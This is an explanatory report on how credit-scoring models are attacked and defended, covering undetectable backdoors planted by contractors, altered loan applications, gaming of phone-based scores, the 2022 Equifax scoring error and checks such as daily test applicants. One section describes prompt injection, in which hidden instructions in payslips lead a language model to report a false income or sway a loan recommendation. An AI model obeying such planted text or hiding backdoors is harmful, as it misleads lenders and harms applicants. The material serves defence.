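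Kaneko tested this on four language models, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1023. Under an easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was 512 or more. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models classified 86 to 94% of new sequences correctly, and the defender's classified 85 to 93% correctly. Under a hard rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides' models still classified only about 50% correctly. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but couldn't recognise new triggers.

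Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues' contractor doesn't teach the model anything through labels. It writes the signature check into the program or chooses the random weights. The results fit together once they are sorted by what the attacker controls:

| Result | What the attacker controls | What the defender has | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, signatures | The finished model | Its outputs | Can't detect the backdoor |
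| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, random features | Random numbers in training | All weights and data | Can't detect the backdoor |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | The model before scrambling | All weights | Can't detect the backdoor if honest models are scrambled too |
| Choudhary and colleagues | The finished weights | All weights | Can't tell it from a clean model with added noise |
| Kaneko | Labels in the training data | All weights and labelled triggers | Can reconstruct the trigger rule |

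A contractor who trains the model can do more than an outsider who gets false loans into the training data. The outsider can teach the model to approve requests that end in 13, but can't teach it to verify signatures. One exception is an outsider who also designs the features of the false loans around a secret key, because Kaneko's theorem assumes that the training examples come from the same population as later inputs.

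The theorem is also of limited use to a lender, because it helps reconstruct a backdoor's rule from labelled triggers, not detect that a backdoor exists. A lender that suspects nothing has no labelled triggers, though it might get some if the police seized a broker's client list. Kaneko also tried starting from the model alone, using an existing program that searches for likely triggers. This worked when the trigger was a combination of up to eight words, though it needed more examples as the combination grew, and it mostly failed at ten.

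### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A lender may be able to neutralise a backdoor that it can't detect. To assess an application, the method of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues runs the model on random other applicants and works out the answer from those results. It never relies on the model's output for the application itself.

Suppose a model computes log-odds as −3 + 2u + 0.5m, where u is the share of the credit limit in use and m is the number of missed payments. It has a backdoor, and Ben's altered application lowers his log-odds from −2 to −5. The lender runs the model on two made-up applicants with no missed payments and no trigger, and gets −2.8 for u = 0.1 and −2.4 for u = 0.3. A straight line through these two points gives −2 at Ben's u of 0.5, so the lender correctly refuses him. The full method repeats this calculation with randomly chosen made-up applicants, each of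 whom looks like a typical applicant, and takes the median. The contractor can't corrupt the answers for most typical applicants, because the model would then fail an ordinary accuracy test.

This defence works against any backdoor, however well hidden, but it requires the true relationship between features and outcomes to be simple, meaning close to a straight-line formula, a polynomial or, in another version, a shallow decision tree. It also magnifies small errors. With 20 features, the basic method guarantees log-odds to within 0.1 only if the model is within 0.00025 of the straight-line formula for nearly all applicants. The contractor can still choose the answer within that 0.1 margin, which could decide the outcome for an applicant near the cut-off. Loan records also fit the theorem poorly because they show whether people repaid, not their true log-odds. The tree version handles yes-or-no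 outcomes, but it assumes that every combination of features is equally common.

A more basic problem is that if a linear formula with 20 features describes the lender's borrowers that well, the lender can fit one to its own past loans in a second and doesn't need the contractor's model. The method saves effort when good data are scarce and there are many features, but most established lenders have plenty of good data and few features.

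### Which remedies suit an ordinary scorecard

Many lenders still use a scorecard, a table that gives an applicant points for each feature and adds them up. It might give 40 points for using less than 30% of the credit limit and 25 for using 30 to 50%. With ten features and five bands for each, the whole model is 50 numbers. Applicants can differ in only 5^10, or about 9.8 million, combinations of bands, and a laptop can score them all. The undetectability proofs all assume a model with far too many possible inputs to try, so they don't apply to a scorecard of this size.

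The lender should take the 50 numbers from the contractor and put them into its own program. The contractor's program could check the raw digits for a signature before it sorts applicants into bands. If the lender does the sorting, the last digits of Ben's requested amount never reach the model. A blacklist also becomes nearly impossible, because thousands of people may share Ana's bands. The contractor could still choose bad numbers, but those would affect everyone in a band, and the lender can check them against its past loans.

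For a larger model, such as one with a few hundred decision trees, the best remedy is to retrain it from scratch in-house. Credit data usually fit on one computer, so retraining takes little computing compared with training a language model. Retraining removes anything the contractor put into the model file or the random numbers used in training. It doesn't help if the contractor also prepared the training data, or if the lender's own training software comes from a malicious package.

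*Verifiable training* is meant for lenders that can't do this. The contractor provides a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data, which the lender can check with little computation. But a contractor could give a valid proof and still have used numbers that weren't drawn at random. The lender therefore has to supply the random numbers itself, demand proof that the contractor drew them properly, or have several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues say that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. They see a more serious problem when the lender is paying for expertise as well as computing power. If the contractor designs the program, a proof that the program ran correctly is little evidence that it has no backdoor.

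*Supplying the random numbers* takes the lender little effort and defeats the backdoor in random features, provided the lender can confirm that the contractor used them. If the model is small, the lender can check by rerunning the training with the same numbers and comparing the weights, but that means training the model in-house.

*Added noise* means evaluating the model on several slightly altered copies of an application and averaging the results, so that a trigger in the small digits no longer changes the decision. It protects only against triggers smaller than the noise. A contractor who knows how much noise to expect can use a bigger trigger, or corrupt the model's answers for all applications similar to a chosen applicant's. Too much noise also harms honest applicants. If a lender used just one noisy copy and the noise in u had a standard deviation of 0.1, it would refuse Ana about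 16% of the time. Averaging reduces that risk, but rounding incomes and loan amounts before the model sees them is simpler and treats identical applicants alike.

A lender that buys a large neural network because it can't build one is still legally responsible for its decisions, but can't be sure that the network has no backdoor. It can limit how much applicants, and any contractor advising them, control the network's inputs by getting income from the employer and debts from the credit bureau, and by rounding any figures the applicant fills in.

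## Loan applications altered to deceive the model

An applicant may be able to get a false approval without a secret key from the contractor who built the model, by changing a few ordinary figures on the form that the lender doesn't check. In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020) tested how often this would work against a system already in use at BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg.

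The system decided whether customers could overdraw their accounts. It was a random forest of 500 trees that used 46 features of each request, and it had processed more than 400,000 requests in 30 months. A bank employee reviewed every refusal and could overrule it, but approvals were automatic, so nobody would review an altered request that fooled the model. The attack could change only the 16 features that a customer can influence.

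### Why attacks on images fail on loan forms

Most methods for fooling a model come from image research. They change many pixels slightly, and the result is still a photograph. The figures on a loan form, however, have to be consistent with each other. Suppose a customer earns 3,000 euros a month and repays 1,200 euros of debt, so the debt ratio on the form is 40%. An attack borrowed from image research might lower the ratio to 30% without changing the other two figures. Any program that divides 1,200 by 3,000 will detect the mismatch. To report 30%, the customer also has to claim an income of 4,000 euros or repayments of 900 euros. Other features must be whole numbers or come from a fixed list.

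Ghamizi and colleagues first tried three existing attacks. These reversed the model's decision in 17%, 75% and 80% of cases, but none of the altered requests met the bank's rules about which figures can occur together.

Their own attack imitates breeding. It creates 40 random variants of a refused application and scores each on the model's likelihood of approving it, its distance from the original, the amount requested, and how badly it breaks the rules. It keeps the better variants and replaces the rest with mixtures and random mutations of them, repeating this for 10,000 generations. Rule-breaking counts most in the score, but distance from the original was also essential. Without it, the variants ended up so far from the original that none satisfied the rules.

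The researchers ran this search on 4,000 requests that the bank's model had correctly refused. For 17.2% of them, it found a valid altered version that the model approved, and for 8.45%, one that was also worth more than 1,000 currency units.

An ordinary customer couldn't repeat this search, because it needs the model's estimate for each variant, up to 400,000 for one request. Ghamizi and colleagues think 200 generations may be enough if the attacker picks the starting request well, but that still takes up to 8,000 estimates. An employee with a copy of the model could easily get that many estimates.

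The researchers defended the model with adversarial training, which means training it on deliberately altered examples so that it resists similar alterations. They added 4,000 successful fakes to the training data, marked as requests to refuse, and retrained the forest. When they repeated the search on 4,000 new requests, it found no successful fakes. But they didn't try a different attack on the retrained model or report whether it refused more honest customers.

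They also suggested running both models side by side, because an application that the old one approves and the new one refuses is likely to be a fake. How likely depends on how rare fakes are. If 10 applications in 10,000 are fakes and the models disagree on 1% of the honest ones, the bank will flag about 100 honest customers along with the 10 cheats.

### Four attacks on Lending Club loans

A defence against one attack may fail against another. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, tested this in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*. They used 396,030 Lending Club loans to test logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) adapted for tables. Their attacks altered only features that an applicant could plausibly change: annual income, the ratio of debt payments to income, card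 balance, the share of the credit limit in use, postcode and loan purpose.

The first attack, the fast gradient sign method, finds whether raising or lowering each number makes approval more likely, then moves the number a fixed distance that way. The distance here was a tenth of the number's range, so someone who uses 45% of their credit limit might report 35%. The second attack, projected gradient descent, takes 40 small steps and rechecks the direction after each one. In logistic regression the direction never changes, so the two attacks give identical results.

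DeepFool, the third attack, looks for the smallest change that gets the application approved. With the two-feature model that scored Ana and Ben, the applicant at 45% would report about 40%. The fourth attack, salt-and-pepper noise, replaces some numbers at random with the highest or lowest possible value and swaps some categories. It imitates clumsy falsification or a faulty data feed and isn't designed to get the application approved.

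The table gives the results for logistic regression. "Mixed" means that the researchers trained the model on examples from all the attacks.

| Training data | Test data | AUC | Defaulters caught | Repayers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.904 | 75.8% | 83.9% |
| Clean | Gradient attack | 0.862 | 65.0% | 83.9% |
| Clean | DeepFool | 0.870 | 56.2% | 83.9% |
| Clean | Random corruption | 0.861 | 73.7% | 80.6% |
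| Gradient attack | Clean | 0.898 | 71.0% | 86.0% |
| Gradient attack | Gradient attack | 0.947 | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| Gradient attack | Random corruption | 0.855 | 68.7% | 83.0% |
| Mixed | Clean | 0.900 | 74.6% | 83.8% |
| Mixed | Gradient attack | 0.929 | 83.4% | 83.8% |
| Mixed | Random corruption | 0.858 | 72.2% | 80.8% |

The gradient attack made the undefended model approve 1,335 more of the roughly 62,600 test applicants, and all 1,335 were people who defaulted. DeepFool got more defaulters approved but lowered the AUC less, because it moves them only just past the cut-off, where the model still ranks them as riskier than most people who repay. The gradient attack harmed the neural network and the transformer about as much as it harmed logistic regression.

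Random corruption had the opposite effect on approvals. The number of applicants the model predicted would default rose from 17,453 to 18,817, although it correctly identified slightly fewer real defaulters than before. The increase therefore came from people who repaid their loans, roughly 1,650 more of whom were wrongly refused.

These attacks are cruder than the search by Ghamizi and colleagues. They can raise a borrower's income without lowering the debt ratio to match, which a simple consistency check would catch. The changes are also large. The middle half of the borrowers earned between 45,000 and 90,000 dollars. If the highest income in the data were 250,000 dollars, the gradient attack could add 25,000 dollars to any borrower's income. Niewzwaag and colleagues describe the attacks as stylised and say the attacks omit the checks that lenders make.

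### Why the retrained model did better on altered applications

The model that Niewzwaag and colleagues trained against the gradient attack had an AUC of 0.947 on altered applications and 0.898 on honest ones, so the alterations seem to have made applicants easier to judge. The researchers attribute this to the model learning to recognise the shift, since the attack always moves the numbers by the same amount.

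The table suggests that a model could use an even simpler clue, the alteration itself. The undefended model approved exactly the same share of repayers with and without the gradient attack, so the test evidently altered only the defaulters' applications. Suppose everyone in a group uses between 45% and 50% of their credit limit and half of them default, so the true figures don't help predict who will repay. If every defaulter reports 10 percentage points less than the true figure and nobody else does, a model can pick out the defaulters perfectly, because only they report 35% to 40%. To that model, a real applicant who truthfully reports 37% would look like a defaulter who had lied.

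Real lenders don't get such a clear signal, since some people who exaggerate still repay. The results for DeepFool are more believable because its changes vary in size. Training against DeepFool raised the share of defaulters caught under that attack from 56.2% to 76.8%, about the same share that the undefended model caught on unaltered data. But this test also altered only the defaulters' applications.

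None of the training did much to reduce wrongful refusals caused by random corruption. The mixed model still refused 19.2% of repayers, compared with 19.4% for the undefended model. Adversarial training can protect a lender from some applicants who lie, but in these tests it did little for honest applicants whose data someone had corrupted.

### A suspiciously accurate model

An AUC of 0.904 is high for loan data. When Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated the experiment on loans from Prosper, another US lending platform, the AUC on clean data was only about 0.70. A common reason for an AUC as high as 0.904 is that the model uses a feature whose value is known only after the loan is granted, such as the amount repaid so far. Jagielski and colleagues' pricing model included that feature.

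None of the features that Niewzwaag and colleagues name records payments on the loan, and they removed the date of issue. The interest rate and loan grade are slightly doubtful because they exist only after the platform has assessed the borrower. But the Prosper data also contain the platform's ratings, so these two features probably don't explain the gap.

The postcode may explain some of the damage that random corruption did on Lending Club. If nearly all the loans in certain postcodes failed, the postcode alone would be enough to predict the outcome, and random corruption, which also swaps postcodes, would do unusual damage by removing that clue. The Prosper results are consistent with this. Prosper used the borrower's state instead of the postcode, and random corruption lowered the AUC of logistic regression by only 0.002, compared with 0.043 on Lending Club. This doesn't prove that the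 postcode is the cause, but it is a good reason not to apply the figure of 1,650 wrongful refusals to real lenders.

Deliberate attacks did more damage on Prosper. The gradient attack cut the neural network's AUC from 0.698 to 0.588, and DeepFool cut it to 0.545, not far above chance. Mixed training raised both figures to about 0.76, though the same clue about who had lied may have helped.

### Paying people to fool a scoring rule

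Real applicants make calls, move money and follow advice from friends rather than calculate gradients. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) studied what people do when they have a reason to fool a model. They gave 1,557 people in Kenya a phone app that imitated "digital credit", small loans that lenders grant based on how someone uses their phone.

Financial regulations prevented the app from making loans, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). Instead, it guessed whether a participant had a high income, for example, and paid up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the guess was favourable. The average weekly payment was about the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, under five dollars.

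Björkegren and colleagues (2026) first paid people to change one behaviour at a time and measured how they responded. In their model, changing a behaviour by d units costs a person ½cd², where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. If each unit earns a reward b, the person gains most by changing the behaviour by b/c units. With money in cents, they estimated c at 0.03 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one. A reward of one cent per unit would therefore lead a person to send about 33 more texts a week, make about two more calls and receive about one more.

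An ordinary scoring rule fits its weights to behaviour from before anyone had a reason to change it. The researchers' alternative fits them to the behaviour expected afterwards:

choose a and b to minimise the average of (y − a − b(x + b/c))²

Here y is the quantity the app predicts, x is the person's normal behaviour, b is the weight on that behaviour and a is a constant. The formula accounts for the fact that people game a behaviour more when its weight is larger. If everyone sent 33 extra texts, the rule could subtract 33 from each person's count. But some people find gaming easier than others do, so the rule usually shifts weight towards behaviour that is harder to change.

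A common alternative is to keep the rule secret and retrain it when people learn to game it. In a simulation in the 2020 version, an ordinary rule had an average squared error of 0.27 before people reacted and 3,961 afterwards. Retraining once on all the data so far reduced the error to 626, and two more rounds reduced it to 4.4. The rule that anticipated gaming started with an error of 1.9. A real lender that relied on retraining would make bad loans during those early rounds.

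In the field experiment, some participants knew only what the app was meant to predict. Others also saw the formula and could move sliders to see how much each change would earn them. Revealing the formula made the ordinary rules 23% less accurate and the new ones 9.3% less accurate. The standard errors are large, at 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points, so the size of the new rules' advantage is uncertain.

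*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) points out that participants who didn't know the formula often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. But a determined fraudster can still work out a secret rule. Bloomberg reported on one who spent months studying a digital lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

The experiment may not predict how borrowers would behave with a real loan at stake. Participants couldn't end up in debt, and the app estimated income poorly to begin with. In the 2020 version, phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income.

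### Changing the facts and lying about them

The Kenyan participants really did send the texts, as the researchers had invited them to, so they didn't lie. Many loan applicants also change their behaviour to improve their scores, and lenders encourage some of this. For example, a lender that tells Ben he uses too much of his available credit gives him a reason to pay down his balance.

Two separate questions matter here: whether what Ben tells the lender is true, and whether he has become more likely to repay.

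| What Ben does | Is the information true? | Is he more likely to repay? | How the lender can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays off part of his card debt | Yes | Probably | Approve him if his score is now good enough |
| Moves a balance for a few days | Yes, on that day | No | Look at several months of balances |
| Sends more texts to raise a phone-based score | Yes | No | Give texts less weight |
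| Claims an income he doesn't have | No | No | Check with his employer or bank |

Only the last row is plainly fraud. Hiding a debt the lender asked about would also be fraud, even if every figure on the form were correct. Moving a balance or sending extra texts exploits a weakness in the rule, and the lender should fix the rule instead of accusing the applicant. If a broker invents the income without telling Ben, the broker commits the fraud.

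*Verification of inputs* works best against outright lies. Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend it alongside adversarial training and checks for implausible or inconsistent figures. If the lender gets Ben's income from his employer and his card balances from the credit bureau, he can't type in better ones. None of this helps if the bureau's own record is false, or if the applicant has stolen someone else's identity.

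The lender may need to check only some applications. Suppose a false income saves a borrower 500 dollars in interest, and getting caught costs the borrower 5,000. Lying loses the borrower money on average once the lender checks more than one application in eleven. The lender should choose them at random, because an attacker who learns what prompts a check can avoid it. It should also include approved applications, which nobody at the Luxembourg bank looked at before the money went out. Random checks won't deter someone who plans to take the money and disappear, so the lender should check every application for a large loan.

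### Instructions hidden in documents

If a lender uses a language model to read payslips, bank statements and employers' letters, attackers can also try to manipulate the model by adding instructions to those documents. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. It can work because the model receives the lender's instructions and the document's text together, and may follow a sentence in the document as if the lender had written it. An attacker can put such a sentence where the software will read it but a person looking at the page won't see it.

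If the language model only extracts figures, the hidden sentence might make it report a higher income. The credit-scoring model would then work properly but calculate the score from a false figure. If the language model also summarises the file or recommends a decision, the sentence might directly influence the summary or recommendation. A hostile person who supplied one of the documents could use the same trick to get an applicant refused.

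*Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* uses an economic model to analyse a similar problem at scientific journals, where referees let AI systems review papers. If AI reviews take little effort, referees may rely on them entirely, and if the reviews are also poor, the review system breaks down. Surprisingly, instructions to the AI hidden in papers can then improve matters. With a moderate chance of getting caught, only researchers with weak papers take the risk. Finding an instruction is therefore evidence that the paper is weak, and referees go back to reading some papers themselves.

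Some of this applies to lending. A lender that finds a hidden instruction has good reason to distrust the file, and the risk of finding more may persuade it to have people read some of the documents. But the model is theoretical and doesn't measure how often such instructions succeed. Authors are also responsible for their own papers, whereas a loan file may contain documents from an employer, an accountant and a broker. A lender that automatically refused Ben because of a hidden sentence might be punishing him for something his broker did.

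A lender can limit the damage by using the language model only to copy figures into fixed fields. A hidden instruction could still change a figure, so the lender should compare the figures with data from the employer or bank. It can also compare the text that the software extracts with what is visible on the page, and have a person look at any differences. If the employer sends payroll data directly to the lender, the lender doesn't need the applicant's payslip.

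### Who pays for the lies and the checks

Honest borrowers pay for some of the deception through higher interest. A lender that makes one-year loans to 1,000 borrowers like Ana breaks even at an interest rate of 9.1%. If 50 people like Ben also get loans by slightly misstating their figures, about six of them default, and the break-even rate rises to 9.3%, which adds about 20 dollars to the interest on a 10,000-dollar loan. If the 50 are instead fraudsters who repay nothing, the rate rises from 9.1% to 14.5%, and each honest borrower pays about 545 dollars more. On these figures, a lender should worry much more about people who never intend to repay than about people who slightly misstate their figures.

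Verifying applications costs money, and it burdens some applicants more than others. Someone with a salaried job can confirm their income in minutes. A self-employed cleaner who earns the same amount in cash may have to collect months of records, or may give up. If the lender ignores any income it can't confirm, the cleaner's real earnings don't count, even though the lender has no evidence of a lie.

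A lender can also adjust its model to allow for false reports. Suppose it has caught several applicants like Ben, who uses 50% of his credit limit but reports 35%, and it decides to add 15 percentage points to everyone's reported figure. This corrects Ben's figure exactly, and his estimated default probability returns to 11.9%. But Ana truthfully reports 30%, which the model now treats as 45%. Her estimated default probability rises to 10.9%, above the 10% cut-off, so the lender refuses her.

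*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* warns that the best rule when everyone games the system perfectly can do great harm when many people don't. The Kenyan results suggest that real people vary a lot in whether they game a system and how well. Björkegren and colleagues' method allows for some of that variation, but it still gives less weight to facts that other people can easily manipulate, even when they are true. If the lender can get Ana's card balance from the credit bureau, it doesn't have to guess whether she lied.

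## Tampering with scoring software in use, and the Equifax error of 2022

For three weeks in the spring of 2022, the credit bureau Equifax sent lenders wrong scores for loan applicants. The settlement of the resulting lawsuit covers about four million people. A software error caused this, not an attack, but the incident shows what happens to applicants when someone changes scoring software after training. Their credit files were correct, and honest answers on the application form could not have helped them.

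### A fixed date in the scoring code

The fullest public account is the *Consent Order* (2025) of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal consumer finance law. According to the order, Equifax put "test code" into its live scoring server on 17 March 2022. The code used a fixed date instead of the current one to calculate some features, such as whether a person had ever been 60 days late on a credit card. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022), which relied on an anonymous industry source, named two more, the number of credit enquiries in the past month and the age of the oldest account. Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

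Suppose the model that scored Ana counts only payments missed in the past two years, and she missed one in February 2020. On 1 April 2022 that missed payment is too old to count, so her default probability is 8.3% and she gets the loan. Now suppose the code still uses 1 January 2022 as the current date. The two years then go back to January 2020, so the missed payment counts, her default probability is 13.0%, and the lender refuses her. The same error helps someone who missed a payment in February 2022, because the code treats that month as the future and doesn't count the missed payment.

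Equifax also sold the wrong features themselves. Some lenders put them into their own models, which then produced wrong scores too.

In August 2022 Equifax said it had fixed the error on 6 April. The CFPB gives 8 April, and so does a newer Equifax statement in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026). If 8 April is right, a lender that used the 6 April date to search for affected applications could have missed two days of them.

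### How far the scores moved

Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, told lenders in *Equifax Coding Error* (2022) that the error might have affected about 12% of scores in the period. Most of the shifts were small on the usual scale of 300 to 850. According to National Mortgage Professional's source, fewer than 9% of mortgage scores moved by up to 10 points, fewer than 3% by 11 to 20 points, and fewer than 1% by more than 20.

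The error was worse at some lenders. The *Class Action Complaint* (2022) that Nydia Jenkins, a Florida borrower, filed against Equifax quotes figures from the Wall Street Journal. At one big bank, 18% of applicants had wrong scores, with an average error of 8 points. At a large car lender, the share was about 10%, and a few applicants went from having no score to one in the 700s, or the reverse.

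In a statement of 2 August 2022, Equifax (2022) said that fewer than 300,000 people's scores had shifted by 25 points or more. The CFPB says that 139,000 people's scores fell by at least 25 points and that more than 600,000 people's scores were at least 10 points too low. The two accounts are compatible if Equifax counted rises as well as falls. In that case, up to 160,000 people had scores at least 25 points too high, and some of them presumably got loans they would not otherwise have got.

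### When a changed score changes the decision

Two days after that statement, Equifax (2022) said its initial analysis indicated that only a small number of people might have received a different decision. A bureau can't establish this alone, because each lender has its own cut-offs and considers more than the score.

Credit scores are commonly designed so that a 20-point drop doubles the estimated odds of default. On such a scale, a score that is 10 points too low makes the estimated odds about 1.41 times as high as they should be.

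| Applicant | Correct default probability | With a score 10 points too low | Decision at a 10% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses 20% of her limit | 6.9% | 9.5% | Approved either way |
| Ana, uses 30% | 8.3% | 11.4% | Approved, then refused |
| Ben, uses 50% | 11.9% | 16.1% | Refused either way |

The same error changes the decision only for Ana, who was close to the cut-off. But a lender that sets interest rates by risk would also charge the first applicant more. Equifax didn't say whether its "small number" includes people who got their loan at a higher interest rate.

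Mortgage applicants have some protection because their lenders often use the middle of three bureaus' scores. If Equifax's score falls from 725 to 700 while the other two bureaus report 690 and 700, the middle score stays at 700.

Nobody has published a count of changed decisions. The CFPB says only that thousands of people may have received less favourable offers.

### What borrowers said they lost

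Jenkins says she was pre-approved in January 2022 for a car loan at about 350 dollars a month. In early April a Toyota dealer refused her, and the refusal letter showed an Equifax score 130 points off. She borrowed through another dealer and now pays 252 dollars every two weeks, according to the *Class Action Complaint*. That is 546 dollars a month, or about 2,350 dollars a year more than the first offer. The complaint doesn't show whether the two loans were for the same amount and length, so the score may not explain the whole difference.

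Six more people joined the case. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Seeks Dismissal In 'Glitch' Lawsuit* (2023) reports that the seven plaintiffs claimed their scores were between 26 and 170 points too low, and that lenders had refused them or given them worse terms. Equifax answered that an employee had made a simple mistake during an update, and that a score, unlike the facts in a credit report, is a professional judgment about a person.

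In September 2023 Judge Leigh Martin May let the plaintiffs pursue their main claim that Equifax had wilfully broken its legal duty to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy. Equifax had pointed out that it was already replacing the old system. According to Maatman, Riley and McCormack's *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax’s Motion To Dismiss* (2023), the judge took this as a sign that the company knew the system was antiquated. She dismissed a demand that Equifax tell each affected person what it had misreported and to whom, because in her view the law doesn't let private plaintiffs obtain such an order.

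The two sides settled in 2026 for 100 million dollars, and Equifax still denies breaking the law. The court gave preliminary approval on 17 August, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). People have until 28 December to claim, and the court will consider final approval on 22 January 2027. ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax credit score settlement claims are due Dec. 28* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs expect each valid claim to pay 95 to 280 dollars.

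Everyone with a valid claim gets the same amount, so someone who lost a loan gets no more than someone whose score changed by one point. A payment of 280 dollars would cover about six weeks of the extra cost that Jenkins describes. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) also includes people whose scores were too high, although the claim form requires them to state that they believe the error harmed them.

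Separately, the CFPB fined Equifax 15 million dollars. That penalty also covers years of failures in how the company handled disputes, according to the CFPB's *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*.

### Who found out, and when

Equifax first told lenders about the error around 20 May 2022, roughly six weeks after it had corrected the code. By then many applicants had received a decision and had bought a car or given up on buying one. National Mortgage Professional broke the story on 27 May and reported that Equifax was not notifying consumers. In August a group of lawmakers asked the company why, according to Senator Warren's office (2022).

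Equifax advised people who thought the error had affected them to ask their lender. But a refused applicant had little reason to think so. If she checked her credit report, as Equifax also recommended, she would find it correct.

The affected people finally learned of the error through the lawsuit. The deadlines in the settlement imply that the first emails went out around 28 September 2026, almost four and a half years after the error. The form of notice in the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* states that a coding issue affected information Equifax reported about the recipient. It doesn't give the wrong score, the correct score or the lender's name, so recipients still can't tell whether the error harmed them.

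### The taxpayers of Norwich

Errors can also enter earlier, when the data is collected. In 1991 the credit bureau TRW listed about 1,400 taxpayers in Norwich, Vermont, as having failed to pay their property taxes. Someone who collected public records for one of TRW's suppliers had copied the list of taxpayers instead of the list of people who were behind on their taxes. TRW's software then processed the false entries as if they were true.

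Unlike Equifax's applicants, the people of Norwich could see the false entry, because it was in their credit files, and the town's own books proved it wrong. TRW could also have caught the error easily, since a small town rarely goes from a handful of tax debtors to 1,400 in one delivery.

### How an intruder could cause the same effects

An intruder could use deployment tampering to get people refused on purpose. They might change only one number in the model file, such as the constant in Ana's formula. Raising it from −3 to −2.7 would raise her default probability to 10.9%. Changing the feature code could reproduce the Equifax error exactly. Halving the credit limits in the data feed from the bureau to the lender would make Ana appear to use 60% of her limit instead of 30%, which would raise her default probability to 14.2%. Lowering the cut-off to 8%, as in the earlier example, would also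 get her refused.

An intruder could also confine the change to one postcode or one employer, which a programmer is unlikely to do by accident. An intruder may come back and change the code again after it is corrected, whereas the Equifax error did not recur once the company fixed it.

Attackers can get into a lender's systems through the software it uses to run models. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported that it had found two models with hidden malicious code on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. Loading either one would have given an outsider control of the computer. The site's scanner had not marked the files as unsafe. The two models looked like a trial of the method, and ReversingLabs identified no victims and no model whose decisions had changed.

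Intruders do get into lenders' systems by more ordinary means. In November 2026 National Mortgage Professional reported that New York regulators had fined the mortgage companies Rocket and Mr. Cooper 6.75 million dollars over security failures. At Mr. Cooper, attackers had exploited weak authentication to steal customers' information, but the report mentions no altered decisions. Nobody appears to have publicly documented an intruder changing a lender's scoring model while it was in use, though a lender without checks would be unlikely to notice such a change.

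### What a daily test would catch

The cheapest check is to keep a set of invented applicants, score them every day and compare the results with the correct ones. Suppose a lender keeps Ana's file, which shows no missed payments and 30% of her limit in use. The software should return 8.3% and "approve".

| What the intruder changes | Result of the daily test | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant in the model file, −3 to −2.7 | 10.9%, refuse | Yes |
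| Cut-off, 10% to 8% | 8.3%, refuse | Only if the test records the decision |
| Cut-off, 10% to 9% | 8.3%, approve | No |
| Feature code, fixed date | 8.3%, approve | No, because she has no missed payments |
| Data feed, credit limits halved | 8.3%, approve | No, because her stored file bypasses the feed |
| Extra rule for one postcode | 8.3%, approve | Only if her file has that postcode |

A lender can close most of these gaps by choosing the test applicants well. An applicant who uses 39% of the limit has a default probability of 9.8%, and one who uses 41% has 10.2%. With both in the set, the lender would notice almost any change in the cut-off. To test the feed, the lender could arrange for the bureau to hold some invented files, then request them in the same way as real ones.

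Dates are harder to test because programmers often fix the date the software uses, so that the right answers stay the same from day to day. A test like that would miss the Equifax error. This may be how a fixed date got into Equifax's test code, though the CFPB doesn't say. At least one test applicant should therefore have a history that moves with the calendar. If her record always shows a payment missed exactly a week ago, the test would reveal a frozen date within about a week.

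An intruder who can read the list of test applicants can make the software score them correctly and everyone else wrongly. The lender can guard against this by rescoring a random sample of the previous day's real applications on a separate computer.

### Other ways to protect a running model

*Signed files* use digital signatures, which a contractor could also abuse to hide a backdoor in a model. The lender signs the version it has tested, and the server runs only that version. This stops an intruder who can replace the file but doesn't have the signing key. The signature has to cover the feature code and the cut-off as well, since an intruder can do as much harm by changing those. A signature doesn't show that the signed version is any good, so if Equifax had signed its test code by mistake, the server would have run it.

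*Control over changes*, which requires a second person to approve new code before it goes live and test code to be kept separate from live code, would have been more relevant to the Equifax error. The CFPB found that Equifax had no reasonable and adequate procedures for updating its scoring code.

*Running a second model in parallel* would probably have exposed the Equifax error fastest. The old version keeps scoring every application for a while after the new one takes over, and the lender compares the two sets of scores. With 12% of scores wrong, 1,000 applications would have produced about 120 differences, probably on the first day. Some differences are normal when the new version is a better model, but an update that isn't supposed to change any scores should produce none. The comparison won't reveal the error if both versions get their features from the same faulty code.

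Alarms on approval rates work when an attack pushes everyone's scores in the same direction. They would have been unreliable for detecting the Equifax error, which moved scores both up and down, so wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals could cancel out in the overall rate. An alarm on the input features would be more sensitive to a frozen date, because the average number of enquiries in the past month would start to drift.

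### Repairing the decisions

Correcting the software does not help the people it has already scored wrongly. A full repair takes six steps, and Equifax and the lenders are known to have taken some of them.

| Step | What is known for 2022 |
|---|---|
| Stop the faulty system | Equifax stopped the error by 8 April, after three weeks |
| Restore a trusted version | Equifax corrected the code and sped up the move to a new system |
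| Identify everyone scored in the period | Equifax listed the affected transactions |
| Rescore them | Equifax calculated corrected scores and sent them to lenders |
| Tell them | Not in 2022; notices went out in 2026 under the settlement |
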